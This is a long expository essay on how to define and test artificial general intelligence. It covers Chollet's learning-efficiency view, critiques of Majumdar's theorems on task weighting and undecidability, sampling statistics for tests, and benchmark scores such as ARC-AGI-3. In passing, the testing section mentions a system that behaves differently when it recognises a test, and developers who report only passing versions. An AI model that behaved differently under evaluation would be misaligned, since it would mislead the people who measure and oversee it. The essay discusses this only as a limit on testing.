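Chollet defines intelligence relative to a stated range of tasks, which he calls the system's scope, instead of looking for neutral weights. He defines it as how efficiently the system acquires new skills over that range. The calculation has to account for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the new tasks differ from anything it had met before (their generalization difficulty).

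Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or practice. Given unlimited examples of a video game, a program could store the right move for every situation and look up the nearest match. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. In Chollet's view, being good at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

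A system with little knowledge and little practice may therefore be more intelligent than a better performer. Suppose two programs reach the same standard in ten unfamiliar games, one after 20 hours of practice in each and the other after 2,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent. If the first program's developers had built in tactics for games of that kind, we can't tell which is more intelligent until we allow for that advantage. Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles, originally called ARC, to make this easier. They assume only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea that the world contains objects.

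The ranking still depends on the scope. Suppose a person needs 10 hours to become good at puzzles with flat shapes and 1,000 hours for puzzles with four-dimensional shapes, while a program needs 100 hours for either. If both kinds count equally, the person averages 505 hours and the program 100. If flat puzzles make up 95 per cent of the scope, the person averages 59.5 hours and is the more efficient learner.

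Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialized too. People are good at finding short routes through a set of points on a map, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, even in places quite unlike those where humans evolved, but would quickly die on Venus or in Jupiter's atmosphere. Physical fitness is general only within a certain range of environments, and he thinks the same is true of human intelligence.

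He concludes that it makes no sense to aim for artificial general intelligence in absolute terms, but that researchers can choose a scope and a level of efficiency within it, including those of humans. He also says that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective. So his definition gives a reason for measuring learning rather than skill, but it leaves the choice of tasks to whoever uses it.

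### Tasks, weights, scoring and budget

Majumdar builds this dependence into a formal definition. In his notation, AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*) means that system *A* has general intelligence relative to a family of tasks *T*, task weights *μ*, a scoring method *Π* and a resource budget *B*. His breadth requirement, for example, is that the tasks on which the system reaches the pass mark make up at least a set share of the total weight, such as 95 per cent.

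Legg and Hutter would leave out the budget of time and computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. That is a good argument against dividing a system's intelligence by the resources it uses, but Majumdar uses the budget as a limit. He has to specify it because the same program may fail a task in a minute and solve it in a week.

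His Theorem 6.1 states that a system can have general intelligence under one set of weights and lack it under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well and then on one it does badly. A single task is not a reasonable test of general intelligence, and he says little in the proof about how his other requirements would apply to one. But more reasonable weights can also change the verdict, as when two testers who weighted housework and investing differently reached opposite verdicts on the same robot.

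Theorem 6.4 considers a standard that holds whatever the weights are. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score that any weighting can give a system is its score on its worst task, because someone could put all the weight there. A system that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three tasks is therefore guaranteed an average of only 0.3. To meet the standard, a system must reach the required score on every task. Majumdar infers that there is no general intelligence independent of the weights, but this standard defines it clearly, and a system could meet it on a finite list of feasible tasks. The standard becomes useless if the list includes something impossible, such as predicting fair coin tosses, because then every system fails.

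Majumdar also allows for a middle course between using a single set of weights and considering every possible set. If people agree only that each of the three tasks should have between 20 and 50 per cent of the weight, the same system's average is lowest when its weakest task has 50 per cent, the next 30 per cent and its best 20 per cent. That average is 0.15 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.57. The system would therefore meet a required average of 0.5 under every weighting in the range, and nobody would have to choose a single one.

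### How small a shift is enough

In Theorem 6.2, Majumdar says that if a system fails any task, an "arbitrarily small" change in the task weights can take away its general intelligence. He measures a change by the largest difference it makes to the total weight of any group of tasks, which is also the share of weight moved. If he is right, nobody could safely apply a result from one set of weights to a slightly different situation.

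But his proof requires the change to be larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failures on 5 per cent of the weight and a system fails on 2 per cent. Moving three percentage points of weight from tasks that it passes to tasks that it fails brings its failures to exactly 5 per cent, so it still passes. Only a larger change can make it fail, whichever tasks a critic chooses, so the breadth requirement has a known safety margin.

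If a system failed on exactly 5 per cent of the tasks, the slightest unfavourable change would make it fail the test. The same is true of anything that only just passes a test with a threshold, and it doesn't make thresholds meaningless. Majumdar's theorem on robustness, which is about changes to the tasks themselves, contains a similar mistake. Under the theorem, any drop in performance beyond the permitted size counts as a violation, although his definition allows such drops on a certain share of tasks.

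One of his other requirements really is as fragile as he says. It requires a system's confidence to match its success rate within every range of confidence, however narrow. Suppose a system fails a task that previously had no weight, after being 91.7 per cent confident, and has a different level of confidence on every other task. Giving that task even a millionth of the weight creates a narrow range in which the system is 91.7 per cent confident and never right. But this shows only that the requirement is too strict, which could be fixed by using ten broad ranges, each with a reasonable share of the tasks.

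A margin of three percentage points is small if a company tests a system on exam questions and then sells it as an office assistant, because most of the weight may move to different tasks. Majumdar is right that a result under one set of weights doesn't automatically carry over to another. How far it carries over depends on the margin and on how different the new tasks are, and testers can measure both.

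### Relative or undefined

Majumdar concludes that a claim of general intelligence is "not false but undefined" if it doesn't specify the tasks. Speed is also relative, but people don't usually call it undefined. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road may be travelling at about 107,000 relative to the sun. Speed limit signs omit the reference because every driver knows it is the road. A claim about speed is incomplete only if the context doesn't supply a reference.

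Rankings by speed can also flip. Relative to the road, a car doing 90 kilometres an hour is faster than a tree. Relative to a train doing 100 in the same direction, the tree is faster, because it moves backwards at 100 kilometres an hour and the car at only 10. The car still has a definite speed relative to each. Likewise, the flip between P and Q, and even Leike and Hutter's more extreme reversals, show that universal intelligence needs a reference machine. They don't show that it is meaningless once someone has chosen one.

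Drivers agree that speed limits refer to speed relative to the road, but people who argue about whether a machine has general intelligence often have different tasks in mind without realizing it. Even once they realize it, they may disagree about which tasks to use, because the choice depends partly on what they value, as with other concepts that both describe and evaluate. Majumdar's criticism is fair where no shared reference exists. He calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors unless they specify the tasks and the scoring, though "incomplete" would be more accurate, since adding that information makes such a prediction testable.

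If we know how fast a train is going, we can convert a car's speed relative to the train into its speed relative to the road. We can't convert an average score from one set of task weights to another in this way, because different task scores can give the same average. A system that averages 0.7 on office and household tasks might score 0.7 on both, or 0.95 on one and 0.45 on the other. But if the testers publish the score for each task, anyone can apply their own weights, and people who disagree about what matters can see whether their disagreement changes the result.

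Small changes in how tasks are weighted often don't change which system ranks higher. Suppose a calculator scores 1 for arithmetic and 0 for everything else, while a person scores 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.9 for everything else. The calculator scores higher overall only if arithmetic has more than about 69 per cent of the weight. People can therefore agree that the person is more generally intelligent without choosing exact weights, as long as none of them thinks that arithmetic makes up more than two thirds of intelligence.

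## What finite testing and computation can decide

A definition of intelligence can be exact even if nobody can tell which systems meet it. Suppose people have agreed on tasks, weights, scoring and a time limit, and count a system as generally intelligent if it fails at most 5 per cent of the tasks by weight. Every system either meets this condition or doesn't. Checking whether a system meets it is harder, because the list of tasks may be endless and a tester can set only some of them. Several arguments against defining intelligence are about the difficulty of checking rather than the definition itself.

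### Fifty-nine successes in a row

Suppose a tester draws 59 tasks at random, with each task's probability of selection equal to its weight, and the system succeeds at all of them. If the system's failure rate were 5 per cent or more, the probability of 59 successes in a row would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. The tester can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

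The 95 per cent describes the method, meaning that a tester who always uses it will pass fewer than one in twenty of the systems that should fail. It is not the chance that a system that passed is good enough. That chance also depends on which systems are tested, and would be zero if they were all bad.

The tester needs 59 randomly drawn tasks whether the full list contains a million tasks or infinitely many. Shieber relied on the same fact when he drew conversations at random. A stricter limit on the failure rate takes more tasks. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299 successes in a row, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995.

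Good systems can fail a test that requires a perfect run. A system that fails only 2 per cent of tasks, well within the limit, has about a 30 per cent chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure. Setting 93 tasks and allowing one failure gives the tester the same confidence and raises that system's chance of passing to 44 per cent.

All these figures hold only if the tester draws the tasks independently from the agreed list. If the 59 questions are rewordings of ten problems, and a system that can solve one version of a problem can solve every version, the tester has only ten independent results. These support a failure rate below 26 per cent, rather than below 5 per cent.

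The system also mustn't know the tasks in advance, since it could then pass with 59 stored answers and fail everything else. Fresh tasks aren't enough if the developer hides failures. If twenty versions of a system each fail 5 per cent of tasks, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass all 59, and the developer could report only that one.

Finally, the system must stay the same. The result doesn't apply to later updates, or to a system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If the definition rewards learning, the system is supposed to change during a task, so the tester has to restore a saved copy before each new task.

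### When no failure is allowed

A definition could require success on every task in an endless list. A single failure would then disqualify a system, but no finite number of successes could prove that it qualified. For example, a system that fails one task in a million will almost certainly succeed at 59 in a row.

Majumdar's Theorem 6.5, on robustness to small changes in the tasks, holds only for a standard this strict. He writes *E* for the set of tasks on which a change such as rewording a question lowers performance by more than the permitted amount, and *μ(E)* for that set's share of the weight. But his definition allows *μ(E)* to be as large as δ, which is above zero.

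The system holds up on the remaining 1 − *μ(E)*, and the proof's last line is

1 − *μ(E)* < 1 ≤ 1 − δ

The second inequality is true only if δ is zero. If δ is 5 per cent and rewording causes a large drop on 1 per cent of tasks, the other 99 per cent show no large drop, which is more than the 95 per cent required.

### Telling two weightings apart

Theorem 6.6 is a more direct argument against testing. Majumdar imagines an evaluator who sees any finite number of randomly drawn tasks, with a full record of what the system did, but doesn't know the task weights. He claims that every rule the evaluator might use to reach a verdict fails for some pair of weight sets. The system has general intelligence under one set and lacks it under the other, but the rule's chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

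His proof starts with weights that cover only tasks the system can do. To get the second set, he moves a share of the weight, larger than the definition tolerates, to one task that the system fails. Suppose the definition tolerates 5 per cent and he moves 6. A sample of *n* tasks drawn with the second set of weights misses the failed task with probability 0.94*ⁿ*, and then it looks exactly like a sample drawn with the first. So if the rule says yes with probability *p* under the first set, it says yes with probability at least 0.94*ⁿ* × *p* under the second. The two chances of being right therefore add up to at most

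*p* + (1 − 0.94*ⁿp*) ≤ 2 − 0.94*ⁿ*

For 59 tasks this limit is about 1.97, not 1, and an evaluator can reach it by answering no if the failed task appears and yes otherwise. This rule is always right under the first set of weights and right about 97 per cent of the time under the second, where its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as tasks are added. An evaluator can therefore easily tell the proof's two cases apart, so the proof doesn't establish the theorem.

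A similar result does hold. Suppose the system fails exactly 5 per cent of tasks under one set of weights, which the definition allows, and 5.0001 per cent under another, which it doesn't. Samples of 59 tasks will look almost the same in both cases. For any rule that decides from such a sample, the chance of accepting the first version and the chance of rejecting the second add up to at most 1.00006. The same problem arises with any larger fixed sample if the two failure rates are close enough. So no fixed number of tasks is enough to sort every system reliably, because some systems will be too close to the threshold.

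But this is true of any threshold on any quantity that people measure with some error, such as an airline's weight limit for suitcases. What matters is how many systems are too close to call:

- To separate systems that fail 2 per cent of tasks from systems that fail 8 per cent, a tester can set 130 tasks and pass anything with five failures or fewer. This gives the right verdict more than 95 per cent of the time for both.
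- To separate 4.9 per cent from 5.1 per cent equally reliably takes almost 130,000 tasks.

A tester who can run only 130 tasks can add a third verdict, "too close to call", for results near the limit.

The theorem also assumes, oddly, that the evaluator doesn't know the weights, although Majumdar insists that anyone who claims AGI must state them. An evaluator who knew them would still face the difficulty near the threshold, because they would have to estimate how often the system fails.

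### Rice's theorem

Sampling never gives certainty, and Majumdar argues in Theorem 7.1 that no program can settle the matter for every system by examining its code. His argument depends on a result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s.

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

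Suppose a program could check perfectly whether any other program doubles every number it receives. Given any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then doubles its own input. If P eventually stops, the new program doubles every number. If P runs forever, the new program never produces an output. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so no such checker can exist.

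*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses an argument much like the one in Turing's proof. It supposes that a program can tell, for any AI model, whether that model always behaves as it should. An opponent then builds a model that contains this checker, runs it on the model's own code, and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about this model whichever verdict it gives.

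Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Majumdar argues that general intelligence, as he defines it, meets both conditions of Rice's theorem, since it depends only on how an agent performs and some agents have it while others don't. If so, no computable procedure, including one that an AI system runs on itself, could certify it correctly in every case. He concludes that plans for self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on a system certifying each new version of itself as generally intelligent. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had already used Rice's theorem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) to argue that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

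### Adding a time limit

Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop, but Majumdar's agents work within a fixed budget. The trick with P therefore fails. If a program has a million steps to run P and then double a number, it can succeed only if P stops within a million steps, which anyone can check by running P for that long.

If there are finitely many tasks, a tester can settle the whole question by running the system on each task until it finishes or time runs out, counting unfinished tasks as failures, adding up the weights of the failed tasks and comparing the total with the limit. If the system makes random choices, it can make only finitely many within the budget, so the tester can work through every combination. The same method works for Majumdar's other requirements if they also involve finitely many tasks and changes to tasks. So in the finite case, there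 is a procedure that Majumdar says can't exist.

The mistake appears in a lemma in his appendix. The lemma describes a simulator that runs an agent on a task and never stops if the agent doesn't finish within the budget. But a simulator that counts steps can stop at the limit and record a failure.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes a related objection to Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem covers a property only if programs that compute the same answers always share it, however slow some of them are. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that gives the same answers but takes a year to reply to each question. Many people would be less willing to call it intelligent. If intelligence requires answering within a time limit, Rice's theorem doesn't cover it, and Fox calls it "a logical error" to infer from the theorem alone that intelligence is undecidable.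 He claims only that nobody has proved intelligence undecidable, not that it is decidable.

Majumdar might reply that he counts two agents as behaving alike only if they do so within the budget, so the slow ChatGPT doesn't behave like the fast one. His lemma about behaviour is true under that definition, but Rice's theorem applies only to properties that don't depend on how fast a program runs.

Checking a system by running it can still take far too long. Melo and colleagues note that a neural network with an input of *L* bits could be tested on all 2*ᴸ* possible inputs, so the question is decidable, but testing them all is impractical. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has some 10³⁰¹ possible values. Sampling is useful here because a few hundred cases can provide an estimate when an exact calculation is impossible.

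Rice's theorem also doesn't stop a system from testing itself. A system allowed an hour per task can't run a new version of itself on 59 tasks within one hour, but it can in 59 hours. If someone else draws the tasks at random, the results are as good as the evidence a human tester would collect the same way.

### What stays undecidable

Without a time limit, Rice's theorem applies in full. Suppose a system first runs a program P and then does every task correctly. The system passes every task if P stops and fails every task otherwise, so tolerating a few failures doesn't make the question easier. Melo and colleagues point out that ordinary chatbots avoid the problem because their operators cut off each reply after a fixed number of steps. The problem returns if someone runs the chatbot in a loop until it declares a job finished.

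The question can also be undecidable when every task has a time limit, if there are infinitely many tasks and later ones allow more time. For example, a system could run P for *n* steps on task number *n*, then answer wrongly if P has stopped and correctly otherwise. Anyone can check its answer to any particular task. But it gets every task right exactly when P never stops, so no program can decide for every such system whether all its answers are correct.

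That example depends on allowing no failures. If the definition allows failures up to a limit, and a computer can calculate the weights, finite testing can eventually decide every case except a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Since the weights add up to 100 per cent, some finite group of tasks accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of the total. Running the system on that group gives its failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and adding tasks narrows the range as far as the tester wants.

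In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees with Melo and colleagues that exhaustive search can check a single finite system. But he proves that, for some ways a system can rewrite itself, no procedure can tell in every case whether the rewrite will change the system from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. The same reasoning applies to whether a system will stay generally intelligent, if the definition of general intelligence sets no time limit.

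He also infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow, because an undecidability proof rules out a single method that works for every system, and a particular system may still be easy to prove things about. For example, a system might learn new facts every day but have to send every output through a filter that it can't alter. Its behaviour would keep changing, but it would never output anything that the filter blocks.

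No procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop, but people have settled the halting question for whole classes of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2016 that about forty very simple programs, idealized machines with five internal states, were believed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved which five-state machines stop when they start with a blank memory.

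### Undecidable and undefined

Majumdar calls a claim of general intelligence undefined if it doesn't specify the tasks, and argues that general intelligence is undecidable once the tasks are specified. These are different objections, because a property must be defined before anyone can prove it undecidable.

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose a program checks the odd numbers in order and stops if it finds a perfect one. Mathematicians don't know whether it will ever stop, but they agree on what stopping would mean. Critics of Weitz's imaginary book had the opposite problem, since they could read every page and still not know whether it was a novel.

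Like halting, the share of tasks that a system fails, given stated weights and time limits, has an exact value even when testers can only estimate it. Two testers who draw separate random samples will get the same figure apart from sampling error.

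## Definitions of general intelligence by benchmark

Several groups have proposed definitions of general intelligence that testers can apply to real machines. For each definition, we can ask whether something intelligent could fail to meet it and whether something unintelligent could meet it.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory. Hendrycks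 and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and arranged the rest into ten areas.

Each area is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities, and a total of 100 across all areas means AGI. For example, GPT-5 earned 7 points for reasoning. It got both points for deduction, 2 of the 4 for induction, both points for working out what other people know, and the single point for planning. It got no points for a card-sorting test in which the solver has to infer a hidden rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

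| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues give totals for only these two models on the definition's website, so the figures don't show how the systems of late 2026 would score.

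The definition describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Graders use the best tests available at the time and reword questions in case a developer has trained the system on them. This makes it hard for a system to pass with memorized answers. It also means two graders may award different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

Most people would score below 100. The sample questions include finding the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*⁻²ˣ from zero to infinity equal 1 (it is 4) and naming the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not just anyone with a degree. A machine could also be a counterexample to the definition. A system that communicated only by text would lose the 20 points for vision and hearing and most of the 8 points for working memory that involve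 images or sounds, so it couldn't score much above 72, even if it reasoned better than any human. This example would still count if a defender answered that the definition sets a standard for machines and so isn't refuted by people who miss it.

An unintelligent system that scores 100 is harder to imagine. It would have to know a great deal, solve unfamiliar problems, follow films and remember last week's conversations. The most plausible example would combine a separate program for each ability on the list and be unable to learn anything else. Reasoning and storing new memories account for only 20 of the 100 points, so a developer might get most of the other 80 with built-in skill, which Chollet doesn't count as intelligence. The 20 points for reasoning and storing memories would be much harder to get that way. A score of 100 would therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence, but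 a system could be generally intelligent without it.

### What a total of 90 can mean

Totals below 100 are harder to interpret. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth scores 9 × 10 + 0 = 90. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if the missing ability is storing memories, the system has a form of amnesia in spite of its high total. With equal weights, the zero could be anywhere:

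- With no points for speed, the system might be a brilliant scholar who takes a week to answer.
- With no points for storing memories, it might resemble Henry Molaison.
- With no points for reasoning, it might know a great deal and be unable to solve any unfamiliar problem.

A system that scores 9 in every area also totals 90. If the slow scholar is generally intelligent and the system that can't reason is not, the total alone violates the same-scores condition. Lowering the pass mark makes this worse, because a mark low enough to admit the text-only system (72) would also admit the system that can't reason.

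Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that no such system would exist, because the abilities depend on one another. For instance, advanced mathematics requires reasoning, so a system that couldn't reason would lose points in mathematics too. That is plausible, but the system would have to lose more than 18 further points to fall below a pass mark of 72.

A simpler remedy is to apply a rule to the ten individual scores instead of the total, such as requiring at least 7 points for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile for this reason. They also say that their weights, which give 1 point each to planning and to moving a mouse pointer quickly, are only one reasonable choice.

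*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a formula that makes it harder for strengths to compensate for a missing ability. It raises each of the ten scores to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Fourati then averages the formula's output over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

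On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 (a slightly earlier figure) to 24. The score of a system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would fall from 90 per cent to about 38. GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4, but it no longer seems more than halfway to AGI.

Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with scores on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles. Those scores are closer to the model's lower figure of 24 per cent than to its ordinary average of 58. But percentages on different tests don't share a scale. An easier set of puzzles would have produced higher scores and made the ordinary average look more accurate.

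The formula also needs an arbitrary replacement for zeros, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati uses one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. One thousandth would give about 31 per cent, and one trillionth about 4 per cent. The measure also has the same problem with Molaison as Reynolds's did, because it makes every ability nearly a necessary condition.

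No method of averaging the scores measures how much work remains. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a follow-up to the definition, sorts the advances still needed into routine engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and shifts on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Two systems that each have ten points left to gain aren't equally close to AGI if one needs only routine engineering and the other needs a new kind of design.

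### Which parts belong to the system

GPT-5 got no points for storing memories partly because Hendrycks and colleagues don't count it as remembering when a chatbot rereads a long record of earlier conversations or searches a database. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another.

One objection is that the line between an ability and a workaround is arbitrary. GPT-5 sometimes writes out intermediate steps before answering, and the graders allow this even though it uses skill with language to help with reasoning. A future system might consist of several programs, including a database, that pass information to one another and are unimpressive alone. Testing that system without its database would be like testing a person with part of the brain switched off.

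Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to separate parts in themselves, since they suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model could serve as its long-term memory. They criticize rereading because it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. This criticism is reasonable, but it is about performance, which testers can measure directly. They could ask the system about something that happened three weeks ago and score the answer, whichever part supplied it. Banning the method in advance adds a condition about how the system works, which a generally intelligent system might not meet.

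### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces a single threshold for general intelligence with a grid of performance and breadth. Breadth is either narrow, meaning a clearly defined set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
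| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the best language models were Competent at writing short essays but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI is the level closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

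The levels classify systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they say that capabilities are easier to measure and matter more for a system's effects on society. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so a definition that required it would be impractical. They also point out that language models succeed without learning as humans do, which suggests that brain-like processes aren't necessary. These are good reasons for a practical classification, but they don't resolve Block's objection that a machine could have the same capabilities as Aunt Bertha without being intelligent. Morris and colleagues allow that future definitions might include measures of processing if researchers get better at seeing what happens inside models.

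Many intelligent people wouldn't reach the Competent level, because the percentiles compare a system only with adults who already have the skill being tested. Suppose the list has 100 skills, from tax accounting to translating Japanese, and someone has 30 of them and is better than the median practitioner at half of those. That person meets the standard on 15 tasks. They could learn many of the other skills, and learning is one of the tasks, but the definition doesn't specify whether to test people before or after they have had time to learn.

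Morris and colleagues deliberately don't list the tasks, which determine whether an unintelligent system could reach a level. They explain that choosing tasks needs many points of view, and that nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do. They want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system hasn't reached a level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system passes nearly everything, including the new tasks, testers can assume for practical purposes that its remaining failures are too unusual to matter.

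Morris and colleagues also hesitate to set a pass mark, saying only that it should be very high and probably below 100 per cent. A system that reaches the median on 85 tasks out of 100 would pass if the mark were 80 per cent and fail if it were 90. The levels are therefore only a plan for a defining set, and they say that finding tasks that are both necessary and sufficient is an unsolved challenge.

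### Passing ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI series is an example of a benchmark that keeps changing. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released the third version in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then win.

The score depends on whether a system wins and how few actions it needs. To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Together, the participants solved every game.

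The best system scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. OpenAI announced the higher figure and said Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

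The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can carry over from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's software condenses long conversations to fit the context window. ARC Prize tested both set-ups at six settings for how much the model reasons.

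| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns describe the same model, so each score depends on the harness as well as the model. Astra worked out nearly all of the games once it could keep its reasoning, so the gap can't be due to an inability to work them out. The Standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself, like an exam for someone who remembers only what is in their notebook. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. Molaison might well have failed, so requiring a pass under them looks too strict as a necessary condition.

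The human participants had their own memories, but no notebook and no way to run programs. Neither harness exactly matches their situation, though the Provider Adapter seems closer on memory. With that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels.

Models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

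A harness may make up for most of the difference between models. Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. If this is right, Opus 5 may have been capable of much more than it showed with the Standard harness, or the new harness may contain its designers' knowledge of such games. Testers could distinguish these explanations by trying the new harness on kinds of games its designers had never seen.

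### What would count as AGI

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of that ability. A system could learn the games quickly and still be unable to learn to run a shop or comfort a child.

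Taken literally, the definition is also too strict to be necessary for general intelligence, because no individual can acquire every skill that at least one human can. After OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, Chollet suggested a more practical sign that AGI has arrived, which is that nobody can still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A single such task would show that AGI hasn't arrived, and repeated failure to find one would be evidence, but not proof, that it has.

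The consultancy Forrester drew the opposite conclusion from the same scores in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its own definition of AGI has three criteria, and it puts Astra just over the threshold on two of them. It credits Astra with writing its own software tools during play and learning within a session. Forrester and ARC Prize agree about what Astra did but disagree about how much a system has to do to count as AGI.

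### Moving the goalposts

Someone who asks for a harder test after a machine passes the old one may be protecting a belief that machines can't be intelligent, or may have discovered that the old test was never sufficient. The request is the same in either case, so we need other evidence to tell why they made it.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its reservation predates Astra's results. But anyone could issue the same warning about every test, and then no result would ever count as proof of AGI.

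The system's performance on new tasks is better evidence. Suppose designers create fifty games with unfamiliar rules that ordinary people can learn in a few minutes. If Astra can't learn most of them, its score on ARC-AGI-3 was never sufficient for general intelligence, or even for learning new games in general. If it learns them as quickly as people do, that explanation for asking for another test no longer holds. Critics may still have good reasons, for example that everyday life differs from games, but they should be able to name an everyday task that people learn easily and the system doesn't.

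The new requirement should also be one that people can meet. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks might test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs better AI systems. Most people have never designed an AI system, so a machine could fail such a test and still learn everything an ordinary person can, just as efficiently. Requiring AGI systems to pass such a test would raise the standard above human level, unless it used forms of innovation that ordinary people manage.

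Finally, it matters whether critics have ever admitted that one of their predictions was false. ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win the games, and it now reports that Astra needed fewer. This counts against the charge that ARC Prize changes its criteria to keep machines from qualifying as intelligent. The charge is stronger against someone who never says which result would change their mind.

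### Optimizing for the test

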